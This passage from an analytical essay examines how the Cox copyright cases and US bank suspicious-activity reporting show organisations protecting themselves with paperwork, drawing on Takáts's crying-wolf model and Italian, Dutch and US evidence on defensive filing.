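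The emails were decisive for the period after 2012. The Eastern District of Virginia explained that the sharp drop in terminations would not by itself have justified judgment without a trial. A provider with the same numbers, but whose employees had not written such emails, could have put its case to a jury.

Neither court objected to a policy of thirteen strikes. Stanford CIS (2018), a law school centre for internet policy, described Cox's failure as "one of implementation, not design", and the appeal judges acknowledged that providers need flexibility in writing such policies. Cox might have kept its protection by faithfully following a lenient policy, even one that stopped little infringement.

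After Cox lost the safe harbour, BMG still had to prove that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, which means sharing responsibility for someone else's infringement. A jury found that Cox had contributed wilfully and awarded $25 million. The Fourth Circuit set the verdict aside because the trial judge had told jurors they could find Cox liable if it "should have known" about the infringement, which is a negligence standard. The law required actual knowledge or wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one strongly suspects. The two sides settled before a second trial.

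### A billion dollars, then nothing

Sony and other music companies brought a larger case against Cox in 2018. They had sent Cox more than 163,000 complaints in 2013 and 2014, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The earlier ruling had already deprived Cox of the safe harbour for the period. A jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1 billion.

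In 2024 the Fourth Circuit overturned the jury's finding that Cox was vicariously liable. Vicarious liability requires a direct profit from the infringement, and the judges saw none because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. They upheld the finding of contributory infringement and ordered a new trial on damages.

The Supreme Court reversed that finding on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. To prove that intent, a copyright owner must show either that the provider induced the infringement, for example by promoting its service as a tool for piracy, or that the service is tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers while knowing that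 they infringe is not enough.

The majority cited the warnings, suspensions and terminations under Cox's discredited programme as evidence that Cox had not encouraged infringement. The same practices had been too insubstantial to qualify Cox for the safe harbour, but here they only had to show that Cox was not promoting piracy, which was much easier.

The music companies had argued that the safe harbour would be pointless if providers had no liability to escape. The majority replied that the DMCA creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete for internet providers, because they no longer faced any realistic prospect of liability, whatever they knew or did. According to the Mass Law Blog, Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that under such a rule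 the safe harbour would not "do anything at all".

A safe harbour is worth the liability it removes, which for an access provider could have been $1 billion before March 2026 and is now close to zero. The record companies dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice within weeks. Later in the year, Van der Sar reported in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the provider RCN was asking a court to dismiss what it described as the last active case of the kind.

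Services that host users' files have more reason to keep complying. They can still face direct liability, which requires no intent, and vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court left unchanged. Ochoa therefore expects them to keep following the takedown procedure, and adds that doing so "helps with appearances". In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie likewise expects most services to want the extra protection.

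Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, told Congress in May 2026 that the ruling had reduced providers' incentives to curb infringement, according to Complete Music Update's *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (2026). Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, answered that the Court had not told providers to ignore infringement. That is true, but Perlmutter seems right about the incentives. The law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, welcome the decision as a correction to copyright law. A good argument for the decision, unrelated to paperwork, is that cutting off a household's internet access is a severe penalty for an accusation, and one connection may serve a whole family or a university residence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability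 for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could investigate whether services stop complying, and could make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory.

### When a record protects and when it convicts

Boca Raton lost because its lifeguards had never received the policy, and Cox lost the safe harbour because its employees had agreed in writing not to follow the company's policy. The judges in both cases asked whether the organisation had done what its documents described, and did not measure how much harm the programme prevented. This test helps detect fraud and empty gestures, but an organisation can pass it by faithfully carrying out a programme that achieves very little.

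Even this limited check can change what an operator buys. In the earlier example, control A is the safety measure that leaves no record and control B is the file. Suppose the injured person's lawyers have a chance q of finding emails that show the file existed only for appearances, and that a court which sees them always finds negligence. The operator's expected cost is then $30 + $80q with B alone, $32 + $40q with both controls, and $52 with A alone. It buys only B if q is below 5 percent, both if q is between 5 and 50 percent, and only A if q is above 50 percent.

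A fairly small risk of exposure is therefore enough to make this operator invest in safety, but only a large risk makes it give up the file. The first threshold depends on the example, in which B alone was only $2 cheaper than both controls to begin with. The calculation also assumes that somebody can still sue. If the operator owes nothing for accidents, as access providers now owe almost nothing for their customers' infringement, it saves money by buying neither control.

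An operator can also lower q without making anyone safer by keeping its employees from writing such emails. Sikes was attempting this when he asked for the word "soft" to stay within the team. Cox's handling of complaints from Rightscorp, BMG's agent, had a similar effect, whatever its purpose. The complaints included offers to settle for a small payment, which Cox considered improper. Cox first deleted them unread and later blocked them at the server, after which it no longer had even a record that they had arrived.

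## How do penalties for missed reports lead banks to report too much?

Cox lost its safe harbour because it could not show that it had carried out its own policy. A US bank can protect itself more simply by filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) on any customer who might later turn out to be a criminal.

### From an alert to a report

Large banks usually run software that checks transactions against rules or against each customer's past behaviour. Four cash deposits of $9,500 in two weeks might set off an alert, because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and people avoiding that report often stay just below the limit. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) describes what happens next. An employee decides whether the alert is a false alarm. If it seems real, staff collect information about the customer and open a case,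 and a more senior employee or a committee decides whether to file a report. Staff then write and submit the report, or record why the bank did not file. FinCEN estimated, from a survey of 13 banks, that 42 percent of cases end in a report. Financial institutions of all types filed about 2.75 million reports in 2019.

The current regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies the standard Fox described to transactions of at least $5,000. A bank must also report a transaction that is merely unusual for the customer, unless it has examined the available facts and knows of a reasonable explanation. It normally has 30 days to report and must not tell the customer.

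The standard covers what a bank "has reason to suspect" as well as what it knows or suspects, so a failure to report is hard to defend. FinCEN created the rule in *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), where it explained that it had chosen the phrase to introduce a concept of due diligence. A bank can therefore apparently break the rule if nobody there was suspicious but somebody should have been. Several banks objected to reporting transactions that they could not definitely link to wrongdoing. FinCEN replied that money launderers take apparently lawful steps, such as opening accounts and wiring funds, for an unlawful purpose.

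The government punishes banks for false negatives, which it discovers when it prosecutes a customer and finds no report on file. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) mentions penalties of $25 million for Riggs Bank and $24 million for Arab Bank. False positives rarely come to light, because the customer isn't told about the report, and the law protects the bank from a lawsuit if he finds out. This protection is sensible, since a bank that feared lawsuits would hesitate to report real criminals, but it leaves banks with only missed reports to worry about. If banks were punished for both kinds of mistake, a vague standard might make them careful to avoid both.

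### Takáts's model

Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, built the first formal model of money laundering enforcement to study how this imbalance affects reporting. The model has one bank, one government and one transfer of money. The example below uses an arbitrary unit of money and numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Chance that the transfer is money laundering | 0.1 |
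| δ | Precision of the bank's signal, meaning the chance that it is right | 0.8 |
| m | Cost to the bank of monitoring the transfer | 0.1 |
| c | Cost to the bank of filing a report | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of investigation: a chance I of discovering the truth costs the government kI² | 50 |
| ρh | Harm that society recovers by prosecuting a case of laundering | 100 |
| F | Fine for laundering that the bank did not report | Varies |

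Events happen in this order:

1. Chance determines whether the transfer is laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor it. If it does, it sees a high signal (suspicious) or a low one.
3. The bank decides whether to report. It cannot report a transfer that it has not monitored.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

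Suppose the bank monitors 1,000 transfers and reports only those with high signals. It will report 80 of the 100 laundering transfers and 180 of the 900 lawful ones. Laundering makes up 31 percent of the reported transfers (80 of 260) and 2.7 percent of the unreported ones (20 of 740). In symbols, the chance of a high signal is p = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ), and the chance of laundering is β₁ = αδ/p after a high signal and β₀ = α(1 − δ)/(1 − p) after a low one.

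If the chance of laundering is β, an investigation gains society βρhI − kI² on average. This is highest at I = βρh/2k, which equals β in this example. The government therefore uncovers the truth about 31 percent of reported transfers and 2.7 percent of unreported ones. The second figure, I₀, matters most to the bank because the government can fine the bank only for transfers the bank did not report.

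### The two thresholds

The fine has to be high enough to make the bank monitor. A bank that does not monitor cannot report, so it expects to pay αI₀F in fines. A bank that monitors and reports high signals pays m for monitoring and pc for filing, and it still risks a fine on the laundering that its signal misses, which costs it α(1 − δ)I₀F. Monitoring is worthwhile if m + pc is no more than αδI₀F, so the lowest fine that works is:

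F* = (m + pc) / (αδI₀) = 0.126 / 0.00216 ≈ 58

The fine must also be low enough that the bank keeps quiet about transfers with low signals. Leaving one unreported costs the bank β₀I₀F on average, while reporting it costs c. The highest fine that works is therefore:

F** = c / (β₀I₀) = 0.1 / 0.00073 ≈ 137

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted | Net gain to society per 100 transfers |
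|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Monitors nothing and reports nothing | 10% | 50 |
| About 58 to 137 | Monitors everything and reports high signals | 25% | 113 |
| Above about 137 | Monitors everything and reports everything | 10% | 30 |

The net gain is the harm recovered minus the costs of investigation, monitoring and filing. Fines do not count, because they only move money from the bank to the government.

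When fines are below 16, the government has no reports to guide it and investigates every transfer with the same 10 percent intensity. (The formula printed in the 2006 paper gives this limit as 1.6 because it omits a factor of α that the underlying condition requires.) When fines are between 16 and 58, neither of the first two outcomes in the table is stable. If the bank doesn't monitor, the government investigates unreported transfers often enough to make monitoring worthwhile, but once the bank monitors, the government investigates them too rarely for monitoring to remain worthwhile.

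Above 137, the bank reports every transfer, so the government learns from a report only that a transfer took place. Takáts calls this dilution "crying wolf". In every row of the table, the government uncovers the truth about 100 of the 1,000 transfers, but it catches 25 launderers when the reports are informative and only 10 when it has to choose blindly. Society would do better with no reports than with a report on everything, since the prosecutions would be the same and nobody would pay for the paperwork. Yet each report still protects the bank completely, so it keeps its evidentiary value even though it no longer helps the government catch launderers.

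This result is unusual in the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker proposed very high penalties to deter criminals. Takáts argues that the bank is an honest informant, so a very high penalty deters no crime by the bank and only distorts what it reports.

In the model, raising fines that are too low improves both reporting and prosecution, so more pressure does not always make reports worse. That may be why *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. The thresholds in the example are no guide to actual fines, because surely fewer than one in ten transfers at a real bank involve money laundering.

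### When no fine works, and what a fee can do

The range between the two thresholds can disappear. F* is no higher than F** only if:

m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

With the example's values of α and δ, the right-hand side is 2.7c. If monitoring costs 0.5 and filing still costs 0.1, the government would need a fine of 243 to make the bank monitor, but any fine above 137 makes the bank report everything. Takáts shows that the government's best choice in that case is to set no fine and do without reports.

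The problem is that one penalty has to control both monitoring and the choice of what to report, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on bonuses. Takáts proposes adding a fee for every report. If the government charges 0.1 per report, filing costs the bank 0.2 in total. The lower threshold for the fine then rises slightly, to 255, while the upper one doubles to 274, so a fine between them works again. The fee can apply to every report and still deter the unnecessary ones, because those are worth least to the bank.

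A fee could also help where a fine is too high and lawmakers refuse to reduce it. With the original costs and a fine of 200, any fee between about 0.05 and 1.18 would restore informative reporting. The main danger is that a higher fee would make the bank stop monitoring.

A fee on reports has the same economic justification as a fee on pollution, even though the reports are meant to help the police. Each extra report makes every other report a little less useful, and the bank that files it does not bear the loss. Takáts suggests returning the money to the industry, since the fee is meant to change behaviour, not raise revenue. A bank's refund could not depend on how many reports it had filed, because that would cancel the incentive. Banks that file many reports would therefore still lose money to banks that file few.

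Nobody knows whether real banks are above or below the limit on m. FinCEN's *Supporting Statement* estimates that a report takes an average of 1.98 hours, while a trade group's survey of 15 large banks gave a figure of 21.41 hours. The trade group did not give enough detail to separate the work of filing from the research that comes before it, so its figure cannot settle the question. FinCEN's 2020 estimate left out the cost of running monitoring systems for lack of data. In April 2026, the government was still seeking clearance for a survey of compliance costs, according to the Treasury Department's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026).

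### Why more harm calls for a smaller fine

In Takáts's model, lawmakers should lower the fines for banks that miss suspicious transfers after a terrorist attack, although their natural response is to raise them. When laundering does more harm, prosecuting it is worth more, so the government investigates harder, including among transfers that nobody reported. A bank's fear of a fine depends on the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, so the fine should fall when discovery becomes more likely.

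If ρh doubles from 100 to 200 in the example, I₀ doubles too and both thresholds halve, to about 29 and 68. A fine of 100 worked well before, but if lawmakers leave it unchanged, the bank now reports everything. In Takáts's model, the government chooses the lowest fine that works, so the best fine falls from 58 to 29.

The argument depends on what the extra investigators do. If they only follow up reports, I₀ doesn't change and the fine can stay the same. A rise in harm also doesn't always require a lower fine, because a fine of 60 would work both before and after the doubling.

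### Three assumptions about information

Takáts assumes that a report conveys only the fact that the bank filed it. An actual suspicious activity report (SAR) has boxes for 18 categories of suspicious activity, a written narrative and room for a list of transactions. A bank that reported everything could therefore mark the few reports it actually found suspicious. It would have little reason not to, because any report, marked or not, protects it from the fine. Excessive reporting would then do much less damage.

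In practice, many reports contain little of this extra information. FinCEN found that about 44 percent of the narratives filed in 2019 were no longer than half a page, and another 39 percent were no longer than a page. A bank may also hesitate to record that it thought a customer was probably innocent, in case the customer turns out to be guilty. The assumption that a report conveys only one bit is too strict, but the investigator may still not learn how suspicious the bank really was.

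Another assumption is that nobody can check afterwards which signal the bank saw. If an examiner could do so reliably, the government could fine only the banks that had ignored a high signal. Even a very large fine would then give a bank with a low signal no reason to report. The FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a manual from a council of US bank regulators, partly supports Takáts by calling the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". But it also allows examiners to review individual decisions. Under the manual, examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its established process and decided not to file, unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A bank that expected both examiners and prosecutors to respect this limit would have less need to file defensively.

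To benefit from it, however, the bank needs a record of why it did not report. FinCEN estimated that writing one takes 25 minutes, compared with 45 minutes to complete and store a simple report that a non-bank, such as a money transmitter, files in a batch. The model assumes that not reporting costs nothing. Suppose that in the example the bank had to spend 0.05 justifying its decision not to report each transfer with a low signal. The upper threshold would fall to 68 and the lower one would rise to 75, so no fine would work. This exaggerates the problem, because real banks document only the cases that get past the first review. Still, requiring banks to justify not reporting can push them towards reporting. Regulators issued new guidance on such documentation in October 2025.

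### Could a machine sort the reports?

Takáts also assumes that the government cannot tell strong reports from weak ones. This assumption seems less plausible now than in 2006. FinCEN keeps the reports in a single database, which it planned from the start to use for analysis, and receiving each report costs the government only about ten cents. If software could rank the reports, investigators would not have to read them all, and excess reports would do less harm.

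How much less depends on the software's accuracy. Suppose that the bank in the example reports everything and the government's software sorts the reports into high and low. Its precision then takes the place of δ in the calculation:

| Precision of the government's software | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% (as good as the bank) | 25% |
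| 90% | 45% |

Mediocre software recovers very little of what the government would have learned from the bank's decisions not to report, but excellent software does better than the bank could. The government has an advantage in building it because it receives reports from many banks. As FinCEN pointed out in 1996, a skilful launderer splits the money among several institutions so that none of them sees all the transactions. Software that compares their reports might find a pattern that no single bank could have noticed. A report that looks useless to the bank could then help reveal that pattern, so reporting too much would be partly beneficial. It would still harm innocent customers, which the model leaves out.

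The software can only use what the bank submits, though. In its 2020 study of paperwork, FinCEN grouped reports by features that a computer can count, such as narrative length and the number of suspects, and found that these could mislead. In a sample from two of the largest non-bank filers, 94 percent of the reports with long narratives were long only because they listed transactions that the filer seemed to have tracked automatically. FinCEN was trying to measure effort, not guilt, but a program meant to detect guilt would face a similar difficulty. The analyst who talked to a customer about his builder knows something that isn't in the account data, and if the bank files thousands of reports automatically, nobody may write it down.

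Banks can also use software to draft reports or to judge customers, and the two uses have opposite effects on the thresholds. Drafting software lowers c, the cost of filing. If it halves that cost to 0.05, the upper threshold falls from 137 to 68, and if it cuts the cost below 0.037, no fine works. Takáts anticipated this and suggested raising the reporting fee as filing became cheaper. Software that judges customers better raises δ. At a precision of 90 percent and the original filing cost, fines between about 108 and 672 work. With both improvements the range is about 99 to 336, still much wider than the original, so in this example better judgement more than offsets the effect of cheaper filing.

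## Do the figures on suspicious activity reports show defensive filing?

Outsiders cannot know what a bank's staff suspected, so they have to infer defensive filing from how many reports banks file and how useful those reports are to the authorities.

### Growth since 2000

US depository institutions, meaning banks, savings institutions and credit unions, filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the figure for each year:

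| Year | Reports by depository institutions | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 162,720 | – |
| 2001 | 203,528 | +25% |
| 2002 | 273,823 | +35% |
| 2003 | 288,343 | +5% |
| 2004 | 381,671 | +32% |
| 2005 | 522,655 | +37% |
| 2006 | 567,080 | +8% |
| 2007 | 649,176 | +14% |

Filings have kept growing since. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* puts the total for all US filers at 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. These totals include reports from casinos, securities firms and money transmitters, so the comparable figure is the 1.25 million for all filers in 2007, not the 649,000 in the table. Regulators' October 2025 guidance came too late to affect the fiscal 2025 total.

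GAO asked regulators, law enforcement agencies and 20 depository institutions why filings had risen so fast up to 2007. They most often mentioned automated monitoring, which flags far more unusual activity than staff can find by hand, and the government's public penalties against a few banks, such as Riggs and AmSouth in 2004. Many of the bankers said the AmSouth case had made the industry fear routine prosecution for failures such as a missing report. Justice Department officials replied that they generally did not pursue a bank over an isolated violation if its programme was otherwise effective.

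The timing fits the bankers' account fairly well. Growth in filings had slowed to 5 percent in 2003, then jumped in the year of the penalties and the year after. But filings had also grown 35 percent in 2002, before either penalty, when banks were newly alert to terrorist financing. The penalties may also have persuaded some banks to buy the software, in which case the two explanations overlap. GAO concluded that nobody could determine how much each cause had contributed.

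Even if the penalties caused the entire rise, the additional reports might not be defensive. Penalties are meant to make institutions look more closely at their customers, and some bankers told GAO that this had happened.

### What officials and bankers said

Fox, FinCEN's director in 2004, was certain that defensive filing was happening and claimed "both empirical and anecdotal evidence" for it. According to Fox, banks often filed on the advice of lawyers or risk managers when the facts did not meet the legal standard. Fox had also heard too many stories of examiners who judged a bank by comparing its number of reports with those of similar-sized banks. Such an examiner treats the number of reports as proof of care, whatever they contain.

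Less than five years later, FinCEN officials told GAO that the agency had analysed defensive filing and found little evidence of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. Three other regulators called the evidence anecdotal.

The officials may have disagreed partly about what "defensive filing" means. Fox defined it as reporting activity that "really is not suspicious". The FinCEN officials interviewed by GAO would not apply the term to a bank that was unsure and filed a complete and accurate report as a precaution. An analyst who mostly believes a customer's story about paying a builder, but reports the withdrawals just in case, might be filing defensively by Fox's definition but would not be by theirs.

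Bankers also disagreed. Representatives of most of the institutions that filed relatively few reports told GAO that they sometimes filed defensively, while representatives of some institutions that filed more said that they generally did not. If both groups were right, defensive reports could be a small part of the national total, because the 31 largest banks and savings institutions filed 44 percent of the reports, although they made up only 0.3 percent of the depository institutions that filed. But a large bank has good reason not to tell a government auditor that it files defensively.

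### The 4 percent that somebody followed up

The banking industry's preferred evidence of waste comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks. In 2017 the 19 banks that took part reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs. They employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. Among the banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to one.

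These banks filed only one SAR for every 25 alerts, so they were clearly not reporting everything, unlike the bank in Takáts's model when fines are too high. They could still have been filing defensively, because most alerts are probably false alarms that any employee can dismiss, and a bank can dismiss all of those and still report every doubtful case.

The 4 percent figure is for the median bank among those that kept records, so multiplying it by 640,000 does not give the number of reports that investigators followed up. A low rate also would not prove that banks were filing in bad faith. Suppose that one transfer in 1,000 involves laundering and that a bank correctly judges 80 percent of both laundering and innocent transfers. If the bank honestly reports every transfer it finds suspicious, only about 4 reports in 1,000 will concern laundering, because innocent transfers are so much more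 common.

Follow-up also misses some uses of the reports, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank that filed it. According to GAO, the FBI, the Secret Service and other agencies began making agreements in 2004 to download the reports in bulk and combine them with their own data. More than 80 teams of federal, state and local investigators also met, usually monthly, to review reports from their areas. Some members of these teams said that a report can become more valuable later, as other reports about the same person arrive. If a report from 2017 helped to solve a case in 2021, the survey would have missed that use.

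The Bank Policy Institute represents the banks that pay for the system, and it presented the survey as an aid to reforming an "outdated and misaligned" regime. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but a count of inquiries received by banks probably understates how useful the reports are, while the government's own statistics probably overstate it.

### How the FBI and the IRS use the reports

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), who handle tax fraud and money laundering, searched the database of bank filings in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, according to IRS (2026), and nearly 80 percent of their investigations had a main subject linked to a SAR. FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people that year who were tied to SARs or other filings under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these reports. SARs or reports of large cash transactions were linked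 to 15 percent of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations and 48 percent of its active investigations in the organised-crime drug programme.

These figures show that investigators consult the reports very often. They are much weaker evidence about defensive filing, because more defensive filing would raise most of them. If banks reported every customer, every investigation of a bank customer would be linked to a SAR.

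The share of investigations that began with a filing is more informative, since in those cases the bank told the government about something it was not already pursuing. At the IRS, that share was 11.7 percent in fiscal 2025. FinCEN attributes 89.3 percent of those investigations to SARs, so about 10.4 percent of all the investigations opened that year began with one. Most of the other investigations that began with a filing came from the automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000.

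Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 criminal investigations in the year and that only about 275 of them originated in bank filings. The post misreads the share begun by SARs alone as 11.7 percent, but its figure of 275 matches the correct share, 10.4 percent. The comparison in the title is unfair, because 21.5 million of the 28.7 million filings were automatic cash reports. The 275 investigations should be compared with the 4.8 million SARs. Even that comparison leaves out investigations that SARs started at the FBI and other agencies, for which FinCEN gives no figures.

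Anthony's criticism of the other statistics is stronger. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in the year, and 91 percent of those who answered its user survey found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. A search may find nothing, and investigators who get information free will naturally say they like having it. FinCEN itself warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. Anthony also recalls a recent panel at which Fox described asking the FBI how it used the data. The FBI answered that the database was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

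A verified address can help an investigation just as much when the bank suspected nothing, so evidence that investigators use the reports cannot show which were sincere and which were defensive. Such evidence can even support filing on everybody, if one ignores the expense to banks and the loss of their customers' privacy.

By Anthony's count, the share of IRS investigations that began with a filing has fallen for four years in a row, while the number of SARs has kept rising. One would expect this pattern if extra reports were making the useful ones harder to find, but changes in the agency's priorities or staffing could also produce it.

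### Inspections in Italy

A better test would compare a bank's reports before and after the pressure on it increased, using a measure of quality that did not come from the bank. Italian data make this possible. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one from 0 to 5 for risk, using software and its analysts' judgement. The authorities also know which banks they inspected and when.

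Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions*, confirmed their earlier finding that the extra reports banks file after an inspection are not mainly low-quality. Gara and colleagues' 2019 working paper, which describes the design in detail, covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

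The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in an inspected bank's reports around the time of its inspection with the change over the same period at banks that nobody inspected. This removes anything that affected all banks alike, such as a new law. In the preferred version, uninspected banks count for more if they resembled the inspected ones in such things as location, transactions and past reporting. It gives these estimates:

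| Outcome, per bank and quarter | Change after an inspection |
|---|---|
| Number of reports | +3.6, or about 18% |
| Chance of filing at least one report | +8 percentage points |
| Reports that the agency rated low risk (0–2) | +1.6 |
| Reports that the agency rated high risk (3–5) | +1.7 |
| Share of reports that the agency rated high risk | +3 points, which could be chance |
| Share of reports that the bank itself rated high risk | +7 points |

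Almost all of the increase in reports came from banks whose inspections ended in disciplinary action. Italian banks therefore responded to legal exposure, but the agency rated the additional reports about as highly as the old ones. If the banks had been filing only to protect themselves, the share of high-risk reports should have fallen.

The last row of the table is less reassuring, because it shows that banks described more of their reports as high risk after an inspection, but the agency saw no clear change. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may sincerely have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they were. The 2024 article adds data on what investigators did with the reports and finds that the increase extended to reports that mattered to them. It also gives what Gara and colleagues call suggestive evidence that inspected banks tried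 harder and became better at screening.

This is the best evidence against the idea that pressure on banks leads them to file useless reports, but it has limits. Supervisors did not choose banks at random, and the comparison is valid only if reporting at the inspected banks would otherwise have changed in the same way as at the others. The average bank filed 20 reports a quarter while the median bank filed two, so the 18 percent mostly reflects what happened at large banks. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, the two authorities whose inspections they were evaluating.

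More importantly, the result may not apply to the United States. A reprimand from the Bank of Italy is a much milder penalty than the $50 million that AmSouth paid. Takáts's model could fit both countries if Italian banks are in the range where more pressure helps and American banks are beyond it.

### Two more Italian tests

Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at 'Crying Wolf' from a Different Perspective*, built a statistical model of how many reports each Italian bank should file in each province, given its business there, the local economy and the local risk of money laundering. Supervisors can use it to find banks that file suspiciously few reports. The results suggest that banks are not necessarily "crying wolf" by filing too many. But the model's estimates of normal reporting are based on the banks' own filings, so it would not detect over-reporting if all banks did it to the same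 degree.

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* that Italian bankers probably are. They studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy had stopped relying on standard criteria and told banks to judge the risk of each transaction. Banks seemed to need less evidence than before to file a report. The share of reports that the authorities dismissed rose at first and fell later, when the financial intelligence unit had a new computer system. The researchers infer that banks missed fewer launderers but raised more false alarms, which strengthened deterrence but made reporting less accurate.

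However, their measure of how much evidence banks required is weak. They could not observe this standard, so they estimated it from the number of reports per recorded crime, treating more reports per crime as a lower standard. But a bank that became better at spotting launderers would also file more reports per crime, and they would wrongly count this as a drop in its standard. They also had no data on missed launderers, so they deduced that number from their theoretical model.

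The Italian studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues followed the whole country through a change in the rules, whereas Gara and colleagues compared inspected banks with uninspected ones a little later. False alarms could have risen everywhere after 2009 without inspections adding to them. The dismissal rates still suggest that a new duty to use judgement can produce a wave of poor reports while banks learn what the authorities want.

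### Small fines in the Netherlands

The Netherlands, by comparison, hardly punished missed reports. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, report that the highest Dutch fine was €150,000 and that most offenders paid between €175 and €11,250. In the United States, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO had to pay $80 million, hundreds of times the maximum Dutch fine.

In 2005, the Netherlands gave its banks more discretion over what to report, as Italy did a few years later. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer firms, fell by half, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Money laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch authorities judged 48 percent of the banks' reports in 2007 to be truly suspicious. Over roughly the same period, American reports multiplied while money laundering convictions declined. Unger and van Waarden think the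 Dutch experience supports Takáts's case for lower fines, although they doubt American politicians or courts would accept them.

Among several other changes at the time, the Dutch government raised the amount above which banks had to report certain transactions automatically from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports whatever the fines were. The fall also appears only when money transfer firms are left out. With them included, the total rose in 2007 from 172,873 to 214,040, because Western Union and MoneyGram had become subject to the reporting duty.

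The convictions are also hard to interpret. The Dutch agency could combine bank reports with police, tax and social security records, so it could learn more from a mediocre report than FinCEN could. Money laundering had been a separate crime in the Netherlands only since 2001, so convictions may have risen because prosecutors were getting used to the new law. American SARs also cover fraud and other crimes, which convictions for money laundering leave out. The comparison shows that a country can have few reports, tiny fines and a rising number of convictions at the same time, but not that the tiny fines were the reason convictions rose.

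### Banks that report too little

Gao, Pacelli and colleagues argue in *Dirty Money* that a high number of SARs can be a sign that banks are too lax rather than too cautious. In their theory, a bank that is short of profit has a reason to be lax about reporting, because lax banks attract customers with something to hide. A lax bank reports a smaller share of its suspicious transactions, but it has more of them. If the increase in suspicious transactions outweighs the drop in the share reported, the laxest banks file the most SARs.

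Data from US counties fit this pattern. Banks filed more SARs where they faced more competition, earned less and had less capital. Counties whose banking markets were one standard deviation more concentrated had 11 to 16 percent fewer SARs. Profits and crime might both depend on the local economy, so Gao and colleagues also looked at banks that had received unexpected deposits from the shale gas boom in other states. SARs fell in counties outside the boom where those banks had branches. The pattern also held when they used reports from casinos and money transmitters to adjust for local crime.

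Gao and colleagues considered defensive filing as a rival explanation. They reasoned that if banks were filing only to protect themselves, the number of SARs would not predict which banks the authorities later caught breaking the rules. They found that banks that filed more SARs were more likely to be caught. This is a good argument against the idea that most SARs are empty, but it doesn't rule out defensive filing. Investigations can take years, and a bank that knows it is in trouble has a strong reason to file more before it is penalized. Cox likewise began terminating many more customers in the months after BMG sued it.

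TD Bank is a plainer case of reporting too little. FinCEN penalised the bank on October 10, 2024, and TD pleaded guilty to criminal charges the same day. According to the Justice Department, TD had held its compliance budget flat for years while the bank grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated monitoring did not cover 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Hardly anyone was looking at those transactions, so the bank rarely considered whether to file SARs on them.

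TD took this risk twenty years after the penalties against Riggs and AmSouth, so large fines do not reliably make banks monitor transactions. But under-reporting at one bank does not rule out defensive filing at another. The same bank can do both, by reporting every doubtful case its software flags while saving money on the software. A national total of 4.8 million reports could include many useless ones and still lack the ones investigators most need.

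### Harm and neglect remain unproven

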